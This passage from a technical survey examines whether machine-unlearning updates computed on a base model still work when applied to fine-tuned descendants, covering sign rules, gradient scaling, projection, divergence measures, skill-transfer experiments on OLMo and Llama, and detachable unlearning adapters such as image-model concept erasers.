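### Adjusting the update to one descendant

A holder can also modify $u$ before adding it. The simplest rule uses only the weights. The holder computes $\tau$ and sets to zero every entry of $u$ whose sign is opposite to that of the entry of $\tau$ in the same position. In the earlier three-weight model, $u$ is (−0.02, 0, 0.05) and $\tau$ is (0.05, 0.10, 0), so the holder would set the first entry of $u$ to zero and add (0, 0, 0.05).

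The evidence for sign rules comes from combining vectors of the same kind. Lin, Dong and colleagues (*CATA*, 2026) had a CLIP model forget five ImageNet classes one after another. For each class, they made a negated task vector from the original model and kept the largest 30% of its entries. At each weight, they summed the entries from all the vectors so far to find the dominant sign, then averaged only the entries with that sign. They added 0.7 times the result to the original model.

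With plain averaging, accuracy on the first forgotten class had risen back to 16% by the fifth request, and accuracy on the fifth class was still 34% after the request to forget it. With CATA, the figures were 0% and 2%. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 59.4% to 57.8% with plain averaging and to 54.3% with CATA. Part of CATA's advantage may be unrelated to conflicts, because if only one of five vectors changes a given weight, plain averaging divides that change by five, while CATA applies it in full.

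Lin and colleagues resolve conflicts between several forget vectors on one model, and Kim and colleagues apply their sign rule to several vectors for the same forget set. Neither compares an unlearning update with a descendant's $\tau$, and there are two reasons to doubt that the rule would work there. First, if fine-tuning has strengthened the unwanted knowledge, the entries of $u$ that oppose $\tau$ could be the ones the holder needs. Second, if the descendant has converged, changing a weight in either direction raises the task loss. If the weights don't interact, an entry $u_i$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}h_i u_i^2$, where $h_i$ is the curvature for that weight, regardless of the sign of $\tau_i$. In the two-weight example no signs conflict, so the rule would leave the harmful update unchanged.

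Instead of keeping or dropping entries, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, scale each one by a weight between 0 and 1,

$$w_i = \frac{|g_{F,i}| + \epsilon}{|g_{F,i}| + |g_{R,i}| + 2\epsilon},$$

where $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the loss on the forget and retain sets and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a parameter has a forget gradient of 3 and a retain gradient of 1, the update keeps 75% of its change there. A second version squares the gradients first, which raises this to 90% and pushes all the weights closer to 0 or 1.

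This set-up is closer to transfer than those in the other experiments. Cai and colleagues made the forget vector by training the base model on the forget set, then subtracted it from a descendant fine-tuned on the whole dataset. However, that descendant had learned the forget data during fine-tuning, whereas the hospital's copy inherited it from the base.

Before scaling, most of the 30 largest entries in the negated vector for TOFU pointed in the direction that raises the loss on the retained authors. In the reported experiments, scaling consistently improved on plain subtraction on both TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. In many cases it also beat methods that unlearn by further training.

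To use this for transfer, the hospital would replace the retain gradient with the gradient on its own task, and the provider would have to supply the forget gradient, another file as large as the model. The hospital's model has trained on medical data and not on the forget set, so its task gradient may be close to zero while the forget gradient is not. The weights would then be close to 1 and protect nothing. Measuring both gradients at the base model avoids this problem, although in Cai and colleagues' experiments, using the original or the fine-tuned model made almost no difference.

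Even then, the formula treats each parameter separately. In the two-weight example, both gradients for the first weight have size 1 at the base, so the holder would add half the update. This would reduce the damage to the task from 0.20 to 0.05, but it would also reduce the extra forgetting from 0.08 to 0.02.

A third approach removes from $u$ the directions that the task uses. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the holder records the inputs that reach the layer while the descendant works on task examples. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions those inputs span, the holder replaces the layer's part of the update, $U$, with

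$$U(I - P).$$

The layer then gives the same output as before on all those examples. If all layers have this form and the holder treats each one the same way, later layers also receive unchanged inputs, so the whole network's answers to them stay the same. In the earlier linear example, projection would turn the move of (1, 1) into (0, 1), very close to the correct (0.1, 1).

Projection requires only the holder's own examples, which makes it the most practical option for someone who can't see the forget set. But a broad task may use every direction, and projection would then remove the entire update. The holder therefore has to protect only the dominant directions, and any unwanted knowledge stored along them survives. Tang and colleagues similarly avoid a strict projection because their forget and retain directions naturally overlap. Cai and colleagues describe a related method, GRU, that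 projects each gradient during unlearning away from the gradients of the retain set. Both methods act on the model that is being unlearned, so projecting a finished update for somebody else's descendant remains untested.

### Fine-tuning before or after the patch

The hospital could also repeat its fine-tuning from the unlearned base, which can repair damage to the task but also undo the deletion.

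The quadratic approximation shows why. Suppose the hospital runs the same gradient descent twice, once from the original base and once from the unlearned one. The two models start out differing by $u$, and after $t$ steps with step size $\eta$ they differ by

$$(I - \eta H_T)^t\, u .$$

With a small enough step size, each step shrinks the difference in directions where the task loss is curved and preserves it where the loss is flat. In the two-weight example with $\eta = 0.02$, the difference shrinks from (0.2, 0) to about (0.04, 0.03) in ten steps. If training continues, both runs end at the same weights, so the update is completely erased.

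Applying the unlearning update $u$ after the hospital's fine-tuning keeps all of $u$ in the weights but makes the model 0.20 worse on the hospital's task. If fine-tuning comes last, it recovers the 0.20 by removing $u$. Both problems come from curvature of the task loss along $u$, so an update confined to directions where that loss is flat would avoid them. Research on whether unlearning survives later fine-tuning is therefore relevant to transfer, though it doesn't test transfer itself.

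Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, measured the cosine of the angle between $u$ and the change that fine-tuning makes to the original model. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. For an update made with NPO, the cosine was −0.92.

Unrelated vectors in a space with billions of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so a cosine of −0.92 is startling. If it held for the hospital's copy and the two changes were equally long, adding $u$ would cancel 92% of the fine-tuning change along the direction of that change. But the same paper treats the vectors for school mathematics and hazardous biology as nearly perpendicular, so the −0.92 needs confirmation on other datasets and unlearning methods. A cosine also leaves out the curvature and can't by itself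 predict how much skill the hospital would lose.

When the researchers fine-tuned the NPO model, its weights moved partly back along the unlearning update, with a cosine of −0.41. With their own method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), the cosine was 0.09, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. ILU adds a penalty to the unlearning loss, computed on a dataset unrelated to the forget set. The penalty is the squared slope of that dataset's loss with respect to a hypothetical multiplier on the model's outputs, fixed at 1. This is meant to keep the model near a stationary point for one ordinary task, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to undo what unlearning changed.

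They unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned each version on six harmless tasks, including mathematics, news classification and sentiment analysis. The penalty used only the mathematics data. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and its second column averages three points in each run over all six tasks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | During fine-tuning (%) |
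|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 63 |
| RMU | 32 | 58 |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 35 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 44 |

The protection extended to the five tasks that the penalty had not used, and the models learned their new tasks about as well with ILU as without it (average accuracy was 82.3% for RMU with ILU and 82.4% for RMU alone). The protection was weaker against fine-tuning on part of the forget set, which raised accuracy to 64% for RMU and 46% for RMU with ILU. In a separate test on BBC news articles, fine-tuning on common-sense puzzles raised an NPO model's score for verbatim recall from 2.5 to 57.3, nearly the 58.4 it had before unlearning, while the score with ILU stayed at zero.

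An ILU update might also transfer better, since its cosine with the fine-tuning change was −0.64 instead of −0.92. Nobody has tested this by adding an ILU update to an existing descendant.

The form of the fine-tuning data matters as well as its subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) study how forgotten facts return when someone trains an unlearned model on data that doesn't contain them. They made a Llama-2-7B model forget ten TOFU authors and focused on questions asking for an author's full name. They compared two kinds of further training data: other facts about the same authors, and full-name questions about different authors. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the first kind had an average similarity of 0.23 to the forgotten questions, and the second had 0.45.

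Under all three unlearning methods tested, training the unlearned model on similarly worded questions brought back more of the forgotten names than training it on facts about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a small amount of training on the questions recovered some names, while training on the facts recovered none. A control model that had never learned about the ten authors produced none of the names after training on both kinds of data, so the returning names must have survived in the unlearned model.

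Yoon and colleagues trace this to the opening phrase that nearly all the forgotten answers shared. Unlearning reduced the probability of that phrase much more than that of the names. When given the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning largely solved the problem. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, no names came back during later training, and supplying the phrase no longer helped recover them. The average score on the retained authors also rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

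If a provider's update mainly suppresses a stock phrase, and the hospital's chatbot was fine-tuned to answer in similar phrases, the chatbot's $\tau$ may counteract the update even if its fine-tuning data never mentions the person. The update could also damage the chatbot's ordinary answers, because they use the phrase too. Yoon and colleagues tested neither possibility, but a provider could reduce both risks by rewording the forget set before computing $u$.

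## How does the effect weaken as descendants diverge?

If the hospital fine-tunes its copy for ten times as long, the copy will usually move further from the base, and the company's update may fit it less well. For small changes, the quadratic approximation from the previous section predicts how the effect varies. Suppose a descendant has moved by $s\tau$, where $s$ sets how far it has gone in a fixed direction. Adding $u$ changes its forget loss by

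$$u^\top g_F + \tfrac{1}{2}u^\top H_F u + s\,\tau^\top H_F u .$$

Only the last part, the cross term, depends on $s$, so the effect changes linearly with distance. In the two-weight example, the effect is $0.28 - 0.20s$. On a model twice as far from the base as the original descendant ($s = 2$), the update lowers the forget loss by 0.12, which would strengthen the unwanted knowledge.

Real fine-tuning doesn't follow a straight line, and the linear approximation fails for large changes. To find out how an update's effect weakens as descendants diverge, researchers need a way to measure divergence, and they need to test the update on models at several distances from the base.

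### Measuring divergence

The simplest measure of divergence is the length of the fine-tuning change relative to the base weights, $\lVert\tau\rVert / \lVert\theta_{\text{base}}\rVert$. For the three-weight model in the first section, this is 0.112 divided by 1.334, or 8.4%. Anyone with both sets of weights can compute it.

The size of the weight change can easily be a misleading measure of divergence. In the two-weight example, fine-tuning in either direction gives a $\tau$ of the same length, but the update raises the forget loss by 0.08 in one case and 0.48 in the other. Reordering a network's hidden units moves the weights a long way without changing any output. For the safety patches of Han and Takahashi, the size of the weight change did not predict which models would benefit.

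Relative length also counts weights that the update doesn't change. McKinney and colleagues changed only two of the matrices in each feed-forward layer, the part of the network that processes each word's activations separately. Those matrices hold 52% of the weights in Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B descends. For hazardous biology, they changed them in only four of the 32 layers, or about 6.5% of the weights. If a hospital fine-tuned only the last ten layers, $\tau$ could be long, yet the update would change the activations leaving the four edited layers exactly as it did in the base model.

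Activation drift takes this into account. For each forget example $x$, let $h(x)$ be the activations that enter a layer the update changes. The drift is

$$\frac{1}{|S_F|}\sum_{x \in S_F}\frac{\lVert h_{\text{descendant}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)\rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{base}}(x)\rVert}.$$

If $U$ is the update's change to a weight matrix and $h(x)$ is that matrix's input on text $x$, the update adds $U h(x)$ to the matrix's output. When fine-tuning has barely changed $h(x)$, the update adds nearly the same thing in the descendant as in the base. How much $h(x)$ changes depends on the text. A medical chatbot's activations may have shifted a lot on medical questions and very little on questions about the person in the Wikipedia article.

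The cosine between the gradients of the forget loss at the base and at the descendant separates the two cases that relative length could not. The gradient is (1, 1) at the base. At the original descendant it is (0, −1), which gives a cosine of −0.71, and at the one that moved the opposite way it is (2, 3), which gives 0.98. The slope of the forget loss along $u$ is a more direct measure. It is 0.2 at the base, 0 at the original descendant, and 0.4 at the other. Computing gradients or drift requires the forget set, so the provider could do it for any copy it can download, but the hospital could not.

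Linear connectivity concerns the straight line between two models. Someone computes the loss at a series of points

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

and looks for a hump, called a loss barrier. With one weight and a loss of $(w^2-1)^2$, the models $w = -1$ and $w = 1$ both have a loss of 0, but the model halfway between them has a loss of 1. If there is no barrier between the base and a descendant on ordinary text, their weights probably still play similar roles. The hospital could check this without the forget set, though a flat line on ordinary text doesn't test what $u$ does to the unwanted knowledge.

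### Fine-tuning changes moved between model versions

The best evidence from models that have diverged by different amounts comes from transferring skills rather than unlearning. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtract the weights of one version of a base model from those of its fine-tuned copy and add the difference to another version. Transferring an unlearning update uses the same arithmetic, with the descendant in place of the second version.

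Fine-tuning changes transferred well from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 base model from those of its chat version, then added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. This raised the Llama 3.1 base model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the 80.5% of Llama 3.1's own chat version. Its average over ten tests rose from 36.8% to 51.2%, compared with 55.2% for the chat version.

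The shortfall does not necessarily mean that the effect weakened. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the patched model scored 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for Llama 3.1's chat version. But Llama 3.0's chat version, the source of the added change, scored only 28.8%, so the change helped the patched model about as much as it had helped its original model.

A multilingual test was closer to the hospital's situation because the receiving model had already had its own chat training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.0 on Turkish for 30,000 steps and added the resulting weight change to the chat version of Llama 3.1. Accuracy on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. The gain for Malagasy was smaller, from 27.6% to 32.3%. For Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 already beat the fine-tuned older model, accuracy fell from 33.0% to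 32.3%.

To vary the distance, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers publish weights saved during training. M1, M2 and M3 come from steps 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 of the main training stage, which used general web text. M4 and M5 come from steps 6,000 and 12,000 of a second stage, which used better web text and specialist material. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting change in weights to each of the other four. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

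| Change added | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From M1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From M2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From M3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From M4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From M5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Its own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Within each stage, changes from a neighbouring checkpoint helped. M5 did slightly better with M4's change than with its own fine-tuning. M3 got 43% of the benefit of its own fine-tuning from M2's change and 21% from M1's.

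The number of training steps between two models is a poor predictor of how well a change transfers between them. M2 and M3 are 329,000 steps apart, and M2's change raised M3's score by 15.4 points. M3 and M4 are only 6,000 steps apart, but M4's change lowered M3's score by 1.8 points. An update from the base could therefore transfer less well to a hospital's model trained briefly on unusual data than to one trained for much longer on familiar text.

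Weight distance can't explain the pattern either. The distance between M3 and M4 is the same in both directions, yet M3's change raised M4's score by 4.1 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of transferred changes. Their five checkpoints come from a single training run in which distance, data and ability changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

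Changes from distant checkpoints could do harm as well as lose their effect. M1's change cut M5's score from 65.5% to 19.6%. An unlearning update that no longer fits a descendant might likewise damage it. A single test may also not show the full effect of a change. M1's change cut M4's GSM8K score by 37 points but raised its score on MATH500, a harder mathematics test, from 11.6% to 19.2%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between linearly connected models, but they did not measure the loss along the line between any two models. Their theoretical argument assumes that the two fine-tuned models are linearly connected and that fine-tuning would change both versions in nearly the same way. The second assumption already implies that the change will transfer, whether or not the models are linearly connected. Lin and colleagues also list weight movement, changes in the loss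 landscape and drift in internal representations as underexplored. Connectivity is a reasonable explanation, but it still needs testing.

### One fixed change at several distances

Transfer uses the same update for every descendant. In another OLMo experiment, Lin and colleagues similarly took the full difference between the finished base model and its chat version and added it to earlier checkpoints. M0 is an early checkpoint that still scored at chance on MMLU, and the third row is a checkpoint 7,000 steps into the second stage. Each cell gives percent accuracy before and after the addition.

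| Receiving model | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 12.2 → 13.3 | 2.5 → 2.0 | 25.0 → 1.4 |
| M3 | 15.7 → 68.3 | 24.4 → 40.2 | 59.8 → 56.7 |
| Second stage, 7,000 steps | 16.1 → 72.1 | 63.7 → 82.8 | 62.6 → 62.2 |
| Finished base | 23.0 → 75.6 | 67.2 → 85.3 | 63.6 → 63.3 |

The gain in following instructions was as large on M3 as on the finished base, but disappeared on M0. Damage to general knowledge appeared sooner. MMLU fell by 0.3 points on the finished base, 3.1 on M3 and 23.6 on M0. If unlearning updates behave the same way, the intended effect could hold up on a descendant while the side effects were already growing.

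How well an update transfers depends on the kind of update as well as the distance between models. This update raised M3's GSM8K score by 15.8 points, whereas the update from M5's mathematics training barely changed it. A provider therefore can't assume that two updates from the same base will work on the same range of descendants.

When transferring weight changes between architectures, Lin and colleagues added them only to layers whose shapes matched. Llama 2's change raised Llama 3.1's GSM8K score by 0.5 points, while direct fine-tuning raised it by 14.6. OLMo 1's change raised OLMo 2's score by 2.8 points, but the reverse transfer lowered OLMo 1's score by 3.7. Separately trained models like these may need their weights realigned before a transfer, which a later section covers.

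In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the loss also depends on the task. They trained small adapters on Qwen2-7B and attached them to its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, so the distance between the base models was the same for every task. The mathematics adapter's score on GSM8K fell from 81.0% with the old model to 40.0% with the new one, while an adapter trained directly on the new model scored 84.9%. The programming adapter scored 75.6% on HumanEval with the new model, slightly above the 75.0% of one trained directly on it.

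Gu and colleagues also compared activations in the two versions after fine-tuning both on mathematics. Patterns in the attention layers, which relate words to one another, stayed similar. Those in the feed-forward layers changed, and in many layers the feed-forward part increased the size of the activations in one version and decreased it in the other. They show this in plots but give no single number for the drift. The feed-forward changes suggest that updates like K-FADE's, which lie entirely in those layers, may transfer poorly.

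To fix this, they switched off random parts of the feed-forward layers while training the adapter, so that it would depend less on the layers' exact contents. The mathematics adapter then scored 84.6% after the move. A provider could try the same when computing an unlearning update, but an update that must remove knowledge stored in those layers may have to depend on them.

Forgetting might weaken differently from skills, because a model can fail at a task for many reasons. When M1's change cut M5's GSM8K score to 19.6%, somebody trying to make M5 forget school mathematics could have mistaken the damage for success. An unlearning update that fits a descendant badly could also keep forget accuracy low by damaging the model, so forget accuracy alone might show no weakening. Lin and colleagues found that more fine-tuning repaired their damaged models, raising the score of M5 with M1's change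 to 78.6%. After an unlearning update, the same repair could bring back the forgotten knowledge.

### Gradients that go out of date

An unlearning method called RELOAD faces a similar problem when a model moves after somebody has stored information about it. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, designed it so that a company can delete a person's data as soon as they ask and unlearn it from the model later. At the end of training, the company stores the gradient of the loss on all its data. When the loss is a sum over examples, subtraction then recovers the forget gradient:

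$$\nabla L(S_F) = \nabla L(\text{all data}) - \nabla L(S_R).$$

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent with the result, resets the weights most closely tied to the forgotten data, and fine-tunes on the retain set.

Subtracting the retain gradient from the stored gradient gives the forget gradient only if both were computed at the same weights. Suppose that for one weight the stored gradient is 0 and the retain gradient is 0.3, so the forget gradient is −0.3. Fine-tuning then changes the model's weights, and the retain gradient becomes 0.8. Subtracting it from the stored gradient now gives −0.8, even if the true forget gradient is still −0.3, so most of the result comes from the change in the weights.

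Newatia and colleagues tested RELOAD on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set with the same classes. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from 30.8% to 99.2%. They then removed a random tenth of the images from one dataset or both, and compared the result with a retrained model over ten random seeds.

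| Source of the forgotten images | Retain accuracy, RELOAD / retrained (%) | Gap in forget accuracy (points) | Gap in membership inference success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.2 / 92.3 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 98.9 / 99.7 | 2.85 | 0.05 |
| Both | 99.7 / 89.4 | 3.88 | 0.02 |

The first row is closest to the opening case because the forgotten data came from the original training. Its gap of 0.57 points is close to the 0.46 that RELOAD achieved on a CIFAR-10 classifier without the second stage. Retain accuracy matched less well. These classifiers also generalised poorly to new images, as the retrained model recognised only 34.6% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 photographs.

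None of these results used a gradient computed before fine-tuning. Newatia and colleagues expected fine-tuning to make the stored gradient unreliable, so they recomputed it over the original and fine-tuning data together. They report no run with the stored gradient, so the size of the error is unknown. The test is evidence that unlearning can work on a descendant when someone computes the update specifically for it, with access to all the data. A hospital that downloaded the company's model would not have the original training set.

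### The missing experiment

No published study appears to plot transferred forgetting against the length of fine-tuning, its learning rate or the amount of continued pretraining. The K-FADE test used one learning rate and one fine-tuning length, and TRACE varied the length only for patches that restore refusals.

TOFU would suit such a study because researchers can build the counterfactual descendants from its comparison model, which never learned the forgotten authors. The experiment could use a forget set of 20 authors.

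1. Compute $u$ once on the base, with K-FADE and at least one other method, and then leave it fixed.
2. Fine-tune the original base for 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 steps on data that never mentions the 20 authors. Repeat with several learning rates at a fixed length, and with increasing amounts of continued pretraining.
3. Add $u$ once to each descendant at $\alpha = 1$. Measure forget accuracy and the loss on the descendant's own task before and after.
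4. Run the same unlearning method afresh on each descendant, choosing its strength so that the task loss ends up the same as after transfer.
5. Give the comparison model the same fine-tuning, to obtain the counterfactual descendants.

The main result would be the share of achievable forgetting that survives the move. With $A$ for accuracy on the forgotten authors, this is

$$r = \frac{A(\text{descendant}) - A(\text{descendant} + u)}{A(\text{descendant}) - A(\text{unlearned afresh})}.$$

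If a descendant answers 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning, 50% after transfer and 20% after fresh unlearning, $r$ is 30/60, or 0.5. The ratio becomes unreliable if long fine-tuning has already erased most of the facts, because little is left to remove.

Relearning speed would help distinguish removal from suppression. The researchers would train each patched model on a few questions about the forgotten authors and count the steps until it regained half of its lost accuracy on the remaining questions. They would do the same for the freshly unlearned models, and measure how quickly the counterfactual descendants reached the same accuracy. If the patched models reached it much sooner than the counterfactual ones, the facts had probably survived in the weights.

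Two controls that need little compute would make the curve easier to interpret. Adding a random vector with the same length as $u$ in every layer would show how much of the lost accuracy was general damage. Scaling one descendant's $\tau$ to a quarter, a half and three quarters of its length would vary distance while keeping direction fixed, without new training. The straight-line prediction at the start of this section should hold for the smallest of these changes, and the experiment would show where it fails.

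The researchers should record relative length, activation drift, gradient alignment and the loss barrier for every descendant. They could then fit each measure to $r$ on some descendants and see which best predicts $r$ for others with different fine-tuning data. If relative length and the barrier on ordinary text predicted $r$ well, they would be the most useful measures for a hospital, which could compute both itself.

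Adding $u$ takes almost no compute, so most of the compute would go to fine-tuning and fresh unlearning. McKinney and colleagues used a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, to run all eight K-FADE steps on Zephyr-7B, and needed two for the TOFU version. A university group could therefore carry out at least the shorter fine-tuning runs.

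## Can forgetting be shipped as a detachable adapter?

A full unlearning update takes up as much space as the model it changes. A low-rank adapter changes the same weights using far fewer numbers, and anyone with a fine-tuned copy can store the adapter in a separate file. The unlearning is then easy to distribute, but also easy to undo by removing the adapter.

### How low-rank adaptation works

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, alongside it. For an input $x$, the layer then computes

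$$Wx + BAx.$$

$A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a correction to the layer's output. The rank $r$ therefore limits how many input directions the adapter can respond to. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With $r = 16$, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% as many as the full matrix. Adapters of this rank on all seven large matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers would have about 40 million entries and take up 80 megabytes at two bytes per entry.

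To merge the adapter, the holder replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, which is the same as adding an unlearning update $u = BA$. The interference term from the earlier section, $\tau^\top H u$, depends on the values in $u$, so storing $u$ more compactly doesn't change it.

Keeping the adapter separate doesn't avoid interference either. Suppose $A$ is (1, 0) and the layer's input on some forgotten text is (2, 1) in the base model, so $A$ produces 2. If the hospital's fine-tuning of earlier layers changes that input to (0.5, 1), $A$ produces 0.5, and the correction is a quarter of its intended size.

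Because the adapter has low rank, the hospital can check its effect on medical answers with little compute. It can run its own medical questions through the model and compute $Ax$ at each adapted layer, which gives only $r$ numbers per token. If they are all close to zero, the adapter will barely change those answers. Large values don't prove damage, but they show which questions the hospital should test first.

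Earlier results on moving low-rank adapters between models are mixed. The TRACE safety patches kept working on fine-tuned models, but Gu and colleagues' mathematics adapter did much worse on a newer base model.

### Concept erasers for image generators

Image generators provide the clearest example of an unlearning adapter that was trained once and then attached to other people's models. In *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained small adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that each erase one concept, such as a cartoon character or a painter's style. They call each adapter a semi-permeable membrane (SPM).

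Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts which part of it to remove, guided by the user's prompt. An SPM changes a layer's output to

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^\top x)\, v_{\text{sig}}.$$

This is a LoRA adapter of rank one. The vector $v_{\text{reg}}$ determines how strongly the eraser reacts to an input, and $v_{\text{sig}}$ is the signal it adds. Together, the vectors for all layers add about 0.05% to the model's size. Ranks of 2, 4 and 8 gave no clear improvement when the researchers erased Mickey Mouse.

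Training needs no images. It uses the original model's own noise predictions, written $\epsilon$ below, for the target concept and for a substitute, which is normally an empty prompt. The eraser learns to make the model's prediction for the target equal to

$$\epsilon(\text{substitute}) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon(\text{target}) - \epsilon(\text{substitute})\big).$$

If the original model predicts 5 for "Snoopy" and 3 for the empty prompt, then with $\eta = 1$ the eraser's new target is 1, which is on the opposite side of the empty-prompt prediction from the original 5.

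A second loss term penalises any change in the predictions for other concepts. Training samples these concepts from the space of text encodings, choosing those more similar to the target less often. If the target is Snoopy, a concept with a similarity of 0.9 is one-ninth as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of 0.1. This lets synonyms change along with the target while distant concepts stay fixed.

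When someone uses the model, a gate sets each eraser's strength using the larger of two numbers: the similarity between the encodings of the prompt and the concept, and the share of the concept's tokens that appear in the prompt. A prompt for a swirling night sky "in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", but it contains the full name, so the eraser acts at full strength.

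Lyu and colleagues generated 800 images for each character and compared SPM with three methods that fine-tune the generator itself. The first two number columns below measure erasure by the similarity between the images and the word "Snoopy" and by the share of images that a classifier matched to the substitute instead of Snoopy. The last three columns measure how much images of other subjects changed, so lower is better.

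| Method | Similarity to Snoopy | Matched to substitute (%) | Change in Mickey | Change in dogs | Change in legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| SPM | 55.5 | 20.1 | 28.4 | 10.1 | 7.4 |
| ESD | 44.5 | 77.6 | 129.1 | 45.9 | 55.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.8 | 5.5 | 110.9 | 96.4 | 55.7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.6 | 0.3 | 53.6 | 75.7 | 47.4 |

SPM had by far the smallest side effects, but the classifier still matched about 80% of its images to Snoopy. Lyu and colleagues argue that the character is visibly gone from their samples, and that lowering the scores further mostly changes the background. They may be right, but accepting their argument means relying on sample images over the measurements.

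Much of the weaker score comes from protecting other concepts. In a test on Mickey Mouse, 78.9% of images matched the substitute when the eraser had neither the second loss nor the gate, compared with 13.5% for the full method. But this stripped-down eraser also changed images of Snoopy more than three times as much as the full method did.

The experiment closest to deleting training data tested the eraser on paintings that the image model had memorised. After the researchers erased *The Starry Night*, the model's version of it had a copy-detection score of 0.09 against the original model's version, where higher scores mean closer copies. Two other Van Gogh paintings scored 0.87 and 0.84, so the eraser left them largely intact.

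### Moving the erasers to other generators

Lyu and colleagues then attached erasers trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, without retraining, to version 1.5 and to three popular community models: Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. This tests whether forgetting itself transfers to models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes, which the safety patches did not test.

The results are sample images, in which the target generally disappears and other subjects remain recognisable. There are no erasure rates or side-effect scores for these models, so the table above can't show how much the effect weakened in transfer. Some samples suggest incomplete erasure. With the cat eraser attached, cats dressed as people sometimes became people with cat ears.

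Nudity was harder to remove. On the original generator, an eraser for the single word "nudity" reduced exposed body parts by 85.3% over 4,703 risky prompts. On community models, the eraser failed at a strength of 1.0 and worked only at 2.0. The settings listed for the nudity experiments include a strength of 2.0, so the original generator may have needed it too, and the result is not clear evidence that descendants need a stronger eraser.

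SPM saves time mainly because each eraser is trained only once. The researchers estimate that erasing 20 concepts from five models and generating 60 images with each takes 24.5 hours of GPU time with SPM and 70.25 with ESD, which has to run again for every model. The estimate leaves out the time a holder would need to test each eraser and adjust its strength.

When a prompt describes Snoopy without naming him, the gate relies entirely on the similarity score, and at a score of 0.46 the eraser would act at less than half strength. The gate also needs the concept's name, so for the person in the Wikipedia article, every holder would receive a file naming somebody who had asked to be forgotten.

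### Adapters for language models

Early work found that plain LoRA was poorly suited to unlearning. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), Cha, Cho and colleagues made GPT-Neo models forget 32 passages that the models could reproduce from their training data. Unlearning by gradient difference raised the smallest model's perplexity on general text from 17.8 to 54.2 with full fine-tuning and to 129.4 with LoRA.

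The choice of which layers to adapt also mattered. LoRA users often adapt only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, but Cha and colleagues found this too weak to make the model forget the passages within 20 passes through the data. Adapting the feed-forward layers succeeded much more often. This is awkward for transfer because those layers also changed most between the model versions Gu and colleagues compared.

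The paper's own method, LoKU, makes two changes. Its loss lowers the probability of the memorised word and raises that of the most likely alternative, and unlike the gradient ascent loss, it can't grow without limit. LoKU also starts the adapter from the part of $W$ that matters most to the forget set, instead of from zero. In the experiment above, LoKU raised perplexity only to 24.0, though full fine-tuning with the new loss did better, at 18.1.

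That starting point makes LoKU's adapter hard to detach. To keep the model's behaviour unchanged at first, LoKU subtracts the initial adapter $B^*A^*$ from the base weights. After training, the layer's weights are

$$W - B^*A^* + BA.$$

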